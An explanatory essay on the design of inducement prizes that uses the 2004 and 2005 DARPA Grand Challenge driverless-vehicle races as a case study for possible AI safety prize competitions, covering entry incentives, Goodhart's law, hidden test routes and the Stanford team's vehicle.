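# The DARPA Grand Challenge as a model for AI safety prize competitions

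## What an inducement prize is and when it suits research

Between 2004 and 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three races for driverless vehicles, known as the DARPA Grand Challenge. For the first two, DARPA announced a task and a time limit and promised cash to the team whose vehicle finished fastest, but paid nobody to build a vehicle. People who want more work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, now cite the races as a precedent. In *AI safety prizes* (2026), an essay on when such prizes make sense, Oscar Delaney credits the races with bringing diverse talent into the field of driverless vehicles.

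An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. In 1714, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. A retroactive prize, such as a Nobel, goes to finished work for which no goal was announced beforehand. Patrick Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* (1999), calls retroactive prizes recognition prizes.

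Sponsors choose the winner of an inducement prize in two main ways, which the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) calls "first-past-the-post" and "best-in-class". In a first-past-the-post contest, the first team to reach the goal wins the money. In a best-in-class contest, the team that has come closest by a deadline wins, though the sponsor may set a minimum standard below which it pays nobody. The desert races were roughly best-in-class with a very high minimum, since the fastest vehicle won only if it finished the course within ten hours. Either kind is winner-takes-all if only first place earns money.

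Most public research money works differently. With a grant, the funder reads proposals, chooses a recipient and pays for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This is push funding. Pull funding, of which a prize is one form, pays only for results. Kalil (2006), in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, illustrates the difference with the X-33, a prototype for a reusable spacecraft. NASA gave the company Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build it, then cancelled the programme over problems with the fuel tanks, and nobody expected the money back. Had NASA offered a prize for a working vehicle, it would have owed nothing. (It might also have had no entrants, which is the other half of the comparison.)

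DARPA got the idea of offering prizes partly from others. The National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, held a workshop on inducement prizes in April 1999 and published its conclusions as *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science*. Congress authorized DARPA to award cash prizes that same year, and DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had reviewed the academy's report in 2003 before choosing driverless vehicles.

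The academy's steering committee saw four advantages over grants and contracts. Prizes require less paperwork from newcomers, shift the risk of failure from the agency to the contestants, can attract money from other sources, and can interest the public. But the committee wanted only limited experiments, with a time limit and regular evaluation, to complement grants rather than replace them. It had little federal experience to draw on. According to the introduction to the National Academies report, the US government then sponsored perhaps one explicit inducement contest, an award for quality management.

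### When a prize is likely to work

Delaney gives three conditions, and the older policy literature mostly agrees with them.

For a prize to suit a research problem, the eventual winner should be hard to predict. If a funder already knows who will solve the problem, it can pay them directly. Kalil's example is the Orteig Prize, which was announced in 1919 and offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. The prevailing view was that the crossing needed a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh made it alone in 1927 in a single-engine plane. A committee choosing one grantee in advance would probably have picked somebody else.

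Some quantitative evidence supports this condition. Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes and so has a stake in the matter, summarises an analysis of 9,661 software contests by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani. Extra competitors lowered average performance, presumably because each had less chance of winning and tried less hard, but they also raised the odds that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The second effect was larger on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, so crowded contests did better on those problems and worse on simpler ones.

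A solution should also be easy to verify. Delaney contrasts mathematical proofs, which are far easier to check than to find, with policy work, where an idea may be harder to judge than to come up with. The National Research Council preferred objective measurements to expert panels, which leave more room for influence and dispute. The longitude prize is the standard example of how judging by panel can go wrong. John Harrison's clocks passed their tests at sea, but astronomers who favoured a rival method had come to dominate the board, and according to Windham it never gave him the prize money.

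Even a prize with an easily checked goal may not attract serious researchers if they think the goal is out of reach. In 1908 a German industrialist's bequest endowed a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The goal was clear, but the prize at first drew eager amateurs and few serious mathematicians, because the latter thought the problem was close to hopeless. Andrew Wiles collected the money in 1997.

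Delaney's remaining condition is fanfare, meaning that the sponsor should want publicity and be able to get it, because reputation can draw more effort than the cash alone would justify. The best evidence comes from Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, who studied the competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. They found that prizes increased patenting and that medals had a larger effect than money. Medals gave inventors a mark of quality to show to buyers. Kalil doubts that prizes can have this effect in every field, since most areas of science will never interest the press or a wealthy backer. Delaney adds that public prizes are poorly suited to sensitive subjects.

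All this is closer to rules of thumb than to a tested theory. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, the one on Victorian farm machinery and similar inventions. They trusted the direction of the result but doubted that it applied to modern prizes. The economic historian Zorina Khan is more critical in *Inventing Prizes* (2015). She treats the longitude prize and other favourite anecdotes as potentially misleading case studies, and her survey of historical records suggests that prize systems often suffered from poor design and arbitrary judging.

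### The entrant's decision

A prize does nothing unless somebody decides to compete for it. A simple way to write down that decision is

p × V + B > C

where p is the team's chance of winning, V is the prize, B is the value of side benefits such as reputation, skills or a product to sell, and C is the cost of competing. The team enters if the left side is larger.

In a hypothetical winner-takes-all contest, a sponsor offers $1 million and twenty equally good teams are interested. One of them is sure to win, so each has a 5% chance, which makes the cash worth 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, to each team. If an entry costs $200,000, no team should compete for the money alone. But if each team also values the side benefits at $180,000, the total comes to $230,000 and all twenty enter.

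Doubling the purse to $2 million would cost the sponsor $1 million more but add only $50,000 to each team's expected cash. A little more press coverage might add as much value for less money, which fits Kudymowa and colleagues' finding that the size of the cash reward is only weakly related to the resulting innovation. A larger field weakens the incentive. With forty teams, the expected cash falls to $25,000 and the total to $205,000, so entry is barely worthwhile. If there is an even chance that nobody will win, the expected cash halves again.

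Delaney suggests that a donor with fast-growing investments does better to promise a prize than to pay grants now, because the money can grow in the meantime. A reader of the essay pointed out that if entrants can earn the same returns, they will discount the distant prize by just as much, which lowers V for them.

The formula leaves out attitudes to risk. Suppose the sponsor splits the million into ten prizes of $100,000. Each of the twenty teams now has a 50% chance of $100,000, which is still worth $50,000, but the split does seem to affect what entrants submit. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a software contest in which they randomly assigned entrants either to a single prize of $15,000 or to the same sum divided among the ten best proposals. About a third of the participants submitted something under each scheme, and average quality was similar, but the single prize produced more novel ideas.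 Teams accounted for nearly all of that difference. Challenge Works interprets the result to mean that people who cannot win a consolation prize have more reason to risk trying an unusual approach, though the evidence comes from one contest with 184 participants. Kudymowa and colleagues also cite work by Hofstetter and others on repeated contests, where winner-takes-all prizes discouraged those who had won nothing the first time.

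### What prizes cost

In the invented contest, twenty teams spend $200,000 each, or $4 million in total, competing for a $1 million prize. Sponsors call this leverage and consider it a main attraction of prizes. The usual example is the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft and whose organisers reported at least $100 million of private investment. Such figures are imprecise. Kudymowa and colleagues collected estimates for that prize ranging from ten to forty times the purse, and they guess that large prizes in general attract two to ten times the purse.

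But the same $4 million may include much duplicated effort. In Brian Wright's 1983 economic model, which Challenge Works also summarises, rival teams repeat one another's work and keep their intermediate findings secret, so together they can spend more than the solution is worth. Khan makes a similar criticism of actual prizes, arguing that the sponsor pays for one success while the losers' investments are a loss to society. Kudymowa and colleagues doubt this, because losers learn things and may sell what they have built. Who is right presumably depends on how much of the losing work survives the contest and whether anyone else can see it. Delaney's remedy is to pay smaller interim prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the teams share what they found.

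Prizes can also shut out teams that think the contest is worthwhile but don't have $200,000 to spend on a 5% chance of winning. Kalil points out that a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics would be useless if physicists first had to raise billions for a particle accelerator. Most researchers and small firms face a milder version of this problem. Combining push funding (grants) with pull funding (prizes) helps. In the example, a $150,000 grant would cut a team's own cost to $50,000.

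Prizes are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for it. Delaney advises great care in setting the winning conditions, since entrants will pursue those conditions and not the purpose behind them. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018), as described by Challenge Works, model an invention with some qualities that the rules can specify and others that they cannot. An entrant who cares only about the cash has no reason to improve the unspecified qualities. Their solution is to let winners keep their patents, so that customers reward whatever the judges could not measure. This suits qualities such as ease of use or low manufacturing cost, but seems less suited to preventing a rare and dangerous fault, which customers may not notice until it has done harm.

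Replacing the measurement with a panel of experts does not remove the difficulty. Delaney expects entrants to work out what the judges like and try to look good to them, and the judging takes up experts' time. Even a well-specified prize can pull people away from something more important. The National Academies report lists this risk among its cautions as a possible "bandwagon effect". The same list includes the question of how sponsors should handle safety and liability during the contest.

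### Showing ability and showing safety

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for a driverless car that can cross a town. If one car does it, with judges at both ends of the route, that proves it is possible, even if the same car failed nineteen times the week before. Now suppose the sponsor wants a car that will not hit a child who runs out between parked vehicles. A single collision would show that the car can fail in this way, but a successful crossing is almost no evidence that it won't. Perhaps no child ran out that day. Even if one did and the car stopped, it might still hit a child who appears from the other side, at dusk, or on a wet road.

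A team can show that its system is able to do a task by succeeding once under the stated conditions, but one clean run is never enough to show that the system is safe. For that, the team has to give good grounds for believing that the system will continue to avoid failure, including in conditions that nobody arranged. How many clean runs this takes, and for what level of safety, is a statistical question.

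Nearly all the famous prizes rewarded showing that something could be done. Windham notes that Lindbergh's flight was a great technical and personal achievement but did not prove that carrying passengers or mail across the Atlantic would be profitable. Nor did it prove that the crossing was safe for passengers. The X Prize asked for slightly more, two flights within two weeks, because its founders wanted a reusable craft. Windham reports that the contest still raised safety concerns, which the organisers handled outside the scoring by requiring each entrant to meet its home country's regulatory requirements on licences, safety features and insurance.

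This makes it hard for a safety prize to meet the condition that a solution be easy to verify. A sponsor can run more tests, but entrants can prepare for any fixed list of tests, so Goodhart's law applies to it as to any other measure. A prize for finding faults is the exception, because judges need to see a supposedly safe system fail only once to know that it can fail.

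## The 2004 desert race and the prize nobody won

The race grew out of two decisions by Congress. One, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, set the armed forces a goal that one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. By 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a handful of slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reports that Larry Jackel, a DARPA programme manager who had tested such vehicles off-road, told a conference that they could get through woods or thick grass but treated shallow puddles and tall weeds as barriers.

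DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* quotes a goal of "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle steered by a soldier at a distance would have counted towards it. DARPA set a stricter requirement for the race by banning remote control.

Congress also let DARPA pay prizes. Under section 2374a of Title 10 of the US Code, which DARPA reprinted in its 2006 report to Congress, the agency could award cash for research and prototypes with a potential military use. It could award up to $10 million in a fiscal year, but any contest paying more than $1 million needed the approval of an under secretary of defense. As the law then stood, the authority was due to expire on 30 September 2007. DARPA set its first purse at $1 million, the most it could offer without that approval.

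### How the rules changed in 2003

DARPA published its first description of the contest on 14 February 2003, discussed a fuller draft with possible entrants at a conference later that month, and issued revised rules in April. The first draft of DARPA's *Rules* described a route of about 250 miles between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. It required teams to cover nearly all the cost of safety. Each had to build its own radio-controlled emergency stop (E-stop) and supply a crewed vehicle to follow the robot with a judge on board.

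The table compares the February drafts, including the conference version of DARPA's *Rules*, with the April version of DARPA's *Rules*.

| | February 2003 | April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Six hours | Ten hours |
| E-stop | Team builds it; team member and judge can use it | DARPA supplies and operates it |
| Chase vehicle | Team supplies and drives it | DARPA supplies and drives it |
| Liability insurance | At least $1 million in the first draft; undecided in the second | No specific requirement |
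| Leaving the route | Time penalty or disqualification | Disqualification |
| Time lost if the E-stop's radio link fails | Counts against the team | Credited back to the team |

Most of these changes made the race cheaper to enter or easier to win. On a 250-mile route, a six-hour limit would have required an average speed of about 42 mph, and a ten-hour limit lowered that to 25 mph. A million dollars of insurance cover would presumably have been harder for a garage team or a high school to get than for a large company.

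DARPA also removed a conflict of interest by taking over the E-stop. Under the February drafts, a team member rode in the chase vehicle within reach of the control, but if anyone used it to prevent a mistake by the robot, such as driving off a bridge, the team could no longer win. The person best placed to notice trouble therefore had a reason to hesitate. In April DARPA gave the decision to its own staff, who had nothing to lose by stopping a vehicle. They could pause it with its systems still running so that it could resume, or disable it permanently.

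In February DARPA was also considering a form of penalty scoring that would add time for a violation, so a team that broke a rule could still win. In April it made disqualification the only penalty. A team could no longer gain by cutting a corner outside the route and accepting a penalty of a few minutes. But because eligible vehicles were ranked only by time, a team gained nothing by driving more carefully than the rules required. DARPA also stated that it made no representation about the safety of any vehicle, even one that had passed its inspection.

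The organisers had thought about Goodhart's law, though they didn't use the term. Their example was an enormous vehicle that could win the race by driving in a straight line and crushing whatever was in the way, without any of the intelligence DARPA wanted. They banned such designs and let the chief judge change the rules at any time, partly to keep out other entries that followed the rules but didn't serve the contest's purpose.

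DARPA would pay $1 million to the team that completed the route in the shortest corrected time, provided that time was ten hours or less. Corrected time ran from a vehicle's departure signal to the finish line, minus credits for stoppages that the vehicle didn't cause. There was no second prize, and DARPA promised no government contract. If nobody won, DARPA would hold the contest again roughly every year until somebody did or its authority to pay prizes expired. Teams kept the rights to their inventions, but DARPA would publish their technical papers after the race.

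### Thirteen vehicles and seven miles

DARPA received 106 applications. It had first said that anyone could take part, but in November 2003 it capped the field at 20 teams, with its race director citing environmental and safety reasons, according to Nextgov's *DARPA approves 19 for Grand Challenge* (2003). It later dropped the cap and accepted 25 teams. It also shortened the route to 142 miles, according to SIGNAL's *Racing Toward Robotics*, so a vehicle needed to average only about 14 mph.

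Twenty teams came to the California Speedway in the week before the race to attempt a 1.3-mile qualifying course. Under the April rules, a vehicle had to pass this trial to start the race. The favourite was Sandstorm, a converted Humvee built by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team. According to the team's own technical report, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), Sandstorm was the only robot to qualify under the rules announced beforehand. DARPA nevertheless let 15 vehicles through, and Route Fifty describes the qualifying runs as mostly a safety check.

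Two of the fifteen withdrew just before the start. On 13 March 2004, the other thirteen set off one at a time from near Barstow, California, towards Primm, Nevada, each followed by a DARPA crew with an emergency stop. Five failed in or near the start area. One locked its brakes, another circled the wrong way and a third flipped over. The race had ended by late morning, and the farthest any vehicle got was 7.4 miles, about 5% of the route.

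Sandstorm covered that distance in 25 minutes, averaging more than 15 mph, which would have been fast enough to win the prize. It also had the most resources. The Red Team had put an estimated $3 million of parts and labour into the vehicle, and 14 people spent the hours before the start refining its route on detailed maps.

Sandstorm hit three fence posts along the way. Urmson and colleagues found that the sensors had detected the posts, but the path-planning software, which had a known weakness, had not steered around them. Sandstorm pushed against the third post for almost two minutes before knocking it over. It later struck a boulder because the planned route ran about a metre left of the road's centre and the software had too little freedom to correct it.

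Sandstorm's run ended on a hairpin bend, where a sharp angle in the planned path caused the software to discard good laser data and follow satellite positions alone. Errors in the position, the planned path and the steering all pushed the vehicle the same way, until it was 1.5 to 2 metres off centre and its left wheels slipped over the edge. It stuck on a rock and spun its front wheels until the rubber melted, and the DARPA crew shut it down. Jay Gowdy, the team's technical adviser, told reporters that Sandstorm lost its sensors when it knocked off its front fender. In the later report, he and his colleagues traced the failure to software and mapping errors instead.

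Sandstorm went farthest in 2004 even though it repeatedly hit things that its own sensors had detected. DARPA did not disqualify it for any of these collisions, and the ranking by distance did not reflect them.

The other leaders failed in more varied ways. SciAutonics II, a dune buggy, got stuck on an embankment at 6.7 miles. Digital Auto Drive, a two-person team with a modified Toyota pickup, reached 6 miles. DARPA paused the pickup there to let a tow truck pass, and when it restarted, it caught on a football-sized rock. John Nagle, whose own team had not got a vehicle to the start, suspected that the pickup's cameras could judge distance only while it was moving, so the safety stop had left it without data. The Golem Group's truck, which its leader had paid for largely with winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, stalled on a hill at 5.2 miles because the team had set the accelerator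 to go no more than halfway down.

### Success or failure

"It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said afterwards. The agency had wanted more people working on the problem. It had stated a similar aim a year earlier, when the first draft of the rules gave the purpose as stimulating interest and speeding up development. SIGNAL reports that officials never expected a finisher, but they seem to have hoped for one. In the week before the race, according to Nextgov's *DARPA racers fall short* (2004), Tether and many colleagues were excited at the possibility.

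The contest attracted more teams than DARPA had expected. *Scientific American*, in a passage the agency later quoted to Congress, put that expectation at perhaps half a dozen. The magazine called the race a "resounding success" and credited it with training a generation of roboticists, a strong claim to make only nine months after the event.

Tether also estimated that the teams' unpaid research was worth at least four or five times what DARPA had spent. On a budget of about $13 million, that comes to between $52 million and $65 million, or more than $2 million for each of the 25 accepted teams. The figure looks high, since the most expensive vehicle cost an estimated $3 million and some teams had very little money. It would be more plausible if the other 80 or so applicants had also spent heavily, but Tether gave no breakdown.

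There is better evidence that people learned from the failures. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, called the results "rather disappointing" and thought the vehicles had not gone far enough to teach anybody much about driving in the desert. But he also concluded that laser scanners that measure one line of ground at a time would not solve the problem, since the most elaborate one ever built had not kept Sandstorm from crashing. The Red Team concluded instead from the same crashes that the software needed to map the vehicle's surroundings rather than react to one scan at a time. DARPA sent staff to interview the teams, and Tether said it would award small contracts to those that shared their innovations. That resembles Delaney's proposed payments for promising failures, except that DARPA had not promised the money in advance.

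Nextgov called the race a "technological bust", and it was one in the sense that no vehicle came close to crossing the desert. DARPA also met its broader aim of stirring up interest, but almost any well-attended event would have done that, so it is little evidence that the prize had worked. The prize's success depended on whether the newcomers would go on to build better vehicles, which nobody could know in March 2004.

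### What the unclaimed prize cost

According to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), staging the race cost about $13 million, less the $1 million prize that nobody won. Keeping the prize money therefore saved DARPA only about 8% of its budget for the race. DARPA spent the other $12 million or so on holding the event, which included assigning 20 biologists to chart desert tortoise burrows along the route and put barriers around them.

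Some of that money also benefited the second race, which cost DARPA $7.8 million plus the prize. DARPA refurbished much of the 2004 equipment for it, including the E-stop system. A sponsor that runs only one contest can't spread its costs this way.

The teams had paid for their own vehicles and won no prize money. The promise to repeat an unclaimed contest was worth something to them because a vehicle that failed in 2004 could be the starting point for the next attempt. In the entry formula, the same spending on C gave a team more than one chance at V. Newcomers could also enter the next contest, though, so a returning team could expect more competition.

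DARPA kept its promise quickly. Tether told the teams at the finish-line party that there would be another race, and DARPA (2014) dates the announcement to the day after the first race. With the under secretary's approval, DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million. It scheduled the second race for 8 October 2005, nearly nineteen months after the first.

Applications rose to 195 for the second race, even though the best result in the first was seven miles out of 142. Such a poor result might have persuaded serious engineers that the goal was hopeless, as happened with the Fermat prize. Only 35 of the applications came from returning teams, about a third of the original applicants, but newcomers more than replaced the teams that dropped out. Because DARPA also raised the purse for the second race, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the larger purse and how much to the first race.

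## The 2005 race: staged selection, a secret route and five finishers

DARPA could allow at most 25 vehicles on the 2005 course, partly for practical reasons and partly because of its permit from the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the land. It had 195 applicants, so it had to turn away at least 170. DARPA told Congress in March 2006 that it did this in three stages. It reviewed applicants' videos, visited each promising team, and then held the National Qualification Event (NQE), a supervised eight-day trial just before the race.

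### From 195 applications to 23 finalists

Each applicant had to send a five-minute video of its vehicle's progress. Only 136 did, and the other 59 dropped out before any judging. At least two technical staff scored each video. They assessed whether the vehicle followed the rules, suited the desert, had capable sensors and might finish the route, and whether the video showed the equipment working. They rejected 18 teams. The video requirement removed about three times as many teams as the judging did, presumably because many teams had nothing to film.

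In May 2005, pairs of DARPA staff spent two and a half hours with each of the remaining 118 teams. Every vehicle made three runs over a standard course of about 200 metres with turns and obstacles. The staff scored how well it stayed within the boundaries, avoided obstacles and took the turns at a reasonable speed. They also assessed how the team was managing its people and resources. Because the staff watched the runs in person, teams could not edit out failures as they could in a video. DARPA invited 40 teams to the NQE and named nine alternates. It revisited the alternates in August and promoted three, bringing the number of semi-finalists to 43.

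Sending judges to the teams also saved the 75 unsuccessful ones a trip to California, which was expensive for teams from the East Coast. According to PBS's profile *Virginia Tech*, that university's team spent more on travel and lodging for the event than on building its two vehicles.

The NQE began on 28 September at the California Speedway with a safety check and a test of the E-stop. Vehicles had to pass this stage before their performance counted. Stanford's team had connected the disable command directly to the engine controls so that a computer fault could not block it.

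Vehicles that passed then attempted a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill, another vehicle to get past and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals, which tested whether they could manage without satellite positioning. The teams knew the route in advance and had at least three tries. DARPA again scored boundaries, obstacles and time. The repeated runs exposed fragile equipment. Some teams didn't get that far. PBS's *Indy Robot Racing Team* reports that the team had spent $400,000 but failed to qualify after a crash during a routine safety check badly misaligned its vehicle's sensors.

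Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, and five completed all three. DARPA sent the 23 best performers to the race.

DARPA seems to have cared about clean driving as well as speed at this stage. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the Stanford team's account of its vehicle, reports that Stanley was the only qualifier to pass through all 50 gates on every run without hitting an obstacle, though it was not the fastest. DARPA let it start second, ahead of the slightly faster Sandstorm. Only time would count in the race itself, as in 2004.

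### How well the early scores predicted the race

DARPA told Congress that scores at all three stages correlated with later results. Teams with good videos tended to do well in the race, and teams with high site-visit scores tended to do well at both the NQE and the race. The correlation between NQE and race performance was especially strong. DARPA took this as validation of its methods but gave no correlation coefficients.

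If the finding is right, it is useful to any sponsor with too many applicants, because judging a video takes very little effort. But DARPA could compare scores with race results only for the 23 teams it let into the race. Leaving out weaker teams usually lowers the measured correlation, so the scores may have predicted results even better across the whole field. The comparison still can't show whether DARPA rejected a team that would have won.

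The scores were also more useful for ranking teams than for identifying vehicles that could finish. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to attempt the NQE course, completed it on its first try but covered only 23 miles of the race. The median finalist covered 26 of the 132 miles.

A simple model shows why. If a vehicle suffers a disabling failure once every M miles on average, and failures are equally likely on every mile, its chance of covering d miles without one is

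e^(−d/M)

A vehicle that fails on average once every 20 miles has an 88% chance of completing the 2.5-mile qualifying course, but only about a 0.1% chance of completing the race. A vehicle with an even chance of finishing the race would have to average 190 miles between failures, and it would complete the qualifying course about 99% of the time. A single qualifying run would therefore hardly distinguish the two. Three runs would distinguish them somewhat better, since the worse vehicle would complete all three 69% of the time and the better one 96%. These numbers are only illustrative because real failures cluster on difficult ground, but any short trial has the same trouble distinguishing reliable vehicles from unreliable ones.

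### A route that nobody could rehearse

DARPA barred teams from the area around the route from 29 July. In August it told them the route's general location so that they could arrange travel, and it released the route itself two hours before the start. Stanford received it at about 4:10 a.m. as a file of 2,935 points, each with a position, a corridor width and a speed limit.

Keeping the route secret made the race a hidden test, meaning that entrants could not see its exact content until they were scored on it. If DARPA had published the route in the summer, a team could have driven it repeatedly, recorded the position of every rock and built a vehicle that did little more than replay the recording. Such a vehicle might have won but been useless on any other road.

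Two hours still left time for some preparation. Carnegie Mellon, which entered Sandstorm again along with a second vehicle called H1ghlander, relied on planning as it had in 2004. PBS's *Red Team* lists terrain mapping, advance route planning and speeds chosen to achieve an intended finishing time among the team's main technologies in 2005. Stanford relied much less on planning. Its program took about 20 seconds on a laptop to smooth the sharp corners in DARPA's file and calculate safe speeds for the turns, and the team gave the vehicle no other information about the course. Both approaches evidently worked, since the three vehicles finished within half an hour of one another.

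Vehicles could not rely on the file alone. At Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, an earth bank extended well into the corridor that DARPA had marked. Stanley drove there an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places.

Although the roads were new to the teams, they were of a familiar kind. Anyone could study the 2004 course, and Stanford tested on it for months. The team noticed that rocks, bushes and fence posts on desert roads are mostly at the edges, so its software steered towards the middle and avoided most obstacles without having to detect them. This rule was sensible for an empty desert road, but it would not have helped with an obstacle in the middle, such as a pedestrian, and the race did not require vehicles to handle one.

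### How Stanley found its way

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on the roof and six computers in the boot. Its team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, and grew to about 50 people. Sebastian Thrun led the team and later launched Google's driverless-car project, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025).

Before both races, DARPA announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course. Stanford concluded that the difficulty lay in software and kept its vehicle close to standard. After the 2005 race, DARPA told Congress that every vehicle had been mechanically able to finish and that the contest was "in large measure a software race".

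Stanley's software built a drivability map by dividing the ground ahead into a grid and labelling each cell drivable, not drivable or unknown. Five laser scanners measured the height of the ground out to about 25 metres. In the simplest version, the software labelled a cell not drivable if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres.

That version didn't work, because an error of less than half a degree in the software's estimate of the vehicle's tilt could make flat ground further ahead appear to contain a wall. On test data, the software marked 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the vehicle off the road. Better equipment for measuring tilt would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

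Stanford solved the problem with statistics instead. The team found that the error grew with the time between two measurements. A 20-centimetre difference between two nearly simultaneous readings is good evidence of a rock, but the same difference between readings taken further apart may only mean that the tilt estimate has drifted. The revised software marked an obstacle only when

P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

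where z₁ and z₂ are the heights of two nearby points, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle and α is the required level of confidence. It assumed that the variance of the error rose in proportion to the time between the readings.

To set δ, α and the size of the error, the team had a person drive over clear ground. The software treated the strip under the wheels as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles, then adjusted the settings until its labels matched these examples as closely as possible. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

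The result is less informative about real obstacles that the software missed. The software marked about 22% of the side strips as obstacles both before and after the change, which suggests that it had not simply become less sensitive. But most of the ground in those strips was flat and harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many rocks it missed. The software also treated unknown ground as drivable when planning a path, so that Stanley would not swerve around puddles or unmapped patches. This saved time, but it meant driving over ground that the sensors had not checked.

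The lasers' range was long enough for speeds up to 25 mph. The team expected to need 35 mph, so it added a camera. The software took the part of the image that the lasers had just found drivable, learned its colours and looked for similar colours further away, sometimes as far as 70 metres. It could adjust from pavement to grass in under a second. Because the colour of safe ground can change, the team used the camera only to control speed, not to steer. If the camera didn't detect a clear path extending 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

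Three parts of the software each calculated a speed, and Stanley drove at the lowest. One based its speed on DARPA's speed limits, bends and obstacles. Another checked for faults such as a lost satellite signal. The last slowed the vehicle on slopes and rough ground. When a bump shook Stanley too hard, this part cut the speed and then raised it gradually, because there are often more ruts near the first. It learned how much shaking to allow, and how quickly to speed up again, from recordings of a human driver.

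### Why reliability mattered more than speed

DARPA's speed limits left the teams little to gain by driving fast. A vehicle that drove exactly at the limits would have needed about six hours, and any time under ten hours qualified for the prize. For 68% of the course, Stanley drove at a limit set either by DARPA or by its own calculations for bends. On most of the rest, it slowed because the ground was rough or steep, or because its camera could not detect a clear path.

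A disabling failure ended a team's race, since nobody could repair or reset a vehicle on the course. Stanford therefore measured its progress by the average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to intervene. In December 2004 that distance was about one mile, though Stanley's first desert test covered 8.5 miles of the 2004 course, farther than any vehicle had gone in the first race. On 16 July 2005, the team tried to drive the whole 2004 course except its public roads. Stanley had six failures, any of which would have ended its race.

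At that point Stanley averaged about 20 miles between failures, like the worse vehicle in the example above. Stanford moved to Arizona and tested full time from August. By the NQE, Stanley had driven itself more than 1,200 miles, the last 418 without a serious failure. The team also stopped developing new features well before the race to avoid introducing new faults.

Stanley's team switched off the car's radar for the race. The radar could detect large obstacles beyond the range of the lasers and had performed well in tests, but its software driver repeatedly caused trouble at the NQE and sometimes froze a computer. The team decided that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast parts of the course and that the camera would probably see them anyway. This was probably the right choice for a single drive on closed roads, though it is less clear that it would be right for a car in daily use.

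Team DAD, which had grown from two people in 2004 to seven, built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers, a more ambitious device than anything on Stanley. Its vehicle covered 26 miles before dropping out. PBS's *Meet the Teams* blames the exit on "a silly mechanical failure" after too little field testing.

### Five finishers

H1ghlander started first on 8 October 2005, and the others followed at five-minute intervals. Stanley steadily gained on H1ghlander, and DARPA paused Stanley twice, for a total of 9 minutes and 20 seconds, to keep the two apart. At mile 101.5, DARPA paused H1ghlander and let Stanley pass. A paused vehicle is a stationary obstacle, so no entrant had to overtake moving traffic.

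Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds by DARPA's figure, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. H1ghlander came third, and KAT-5, entered by a Louisiana insurance company, came fourth. All four finished well within the ten-hour limit. The fifth finisher, a huge military truck called TerraMax, was about 80 miles into the course at sunset, when DARPA stopped it for the safety of the crew following it. It waited overnight with its engine running and finished the next day, but its average speed of 10.2 mph was too slow to qualify. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

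Stanley also had problems. Its laser data stalled 17 times early in the race, for between a third of a second and just over a second, and the badly timed readings created phantom obstacles. Stanley swerved to avoid some of them, once onto the bank beside the road and once on an open lake bed with nothing in the way. The bank happened to be drivable, so the swerves only slowed it down. Thrun and colleagues list the stalls among the race's unexpected difficulties, so the team had not discovered everything that could go wrong, even after 418 clean miles.

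Those stalls also make the ranking harder to interpret. The team estimated that the camera saved Stanley about 12 minutes. Without it, Stanley might have finished behind Sandstorm. The margins were so small that the order of the first few vehicles depended partly on luck. The gap between them and the vehicles that broke down is stronger evidence of good engineering.

### Technical papers for everyone

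DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper on its vehicle's design, sensors, software and testing plan, and posted the papers on the event's website. This partly answers Brian Wright's objection about duplicated and secret work. Teams could still duplicate effort before the race, but later engineers could read what every team had tried, including the losing teams, whose work usually goes unseen in a contest.

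The winning team's paper also shows the limits of the requirement. Stanford wrote a ten-page overview for general readers before the race. It explains the drivability map and reports the six failures in July, but it doesn't give enough detail for a reader to have rebuilt Stanley. Most of the mathematics appeared in a 32-page journal article the following year. The insurance company's team also expanded on its work later, in the book chapter *KAT-5* (Trepagnier, Nagel and colleagues, 2007). DARPA's rule guaranteed a basic account from every team, but the teams seem to have published the details because they wanted academic credit. A contest whose entrants have no reason to publish would need a stricter rule.

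### What the race cost DARPA and the teams

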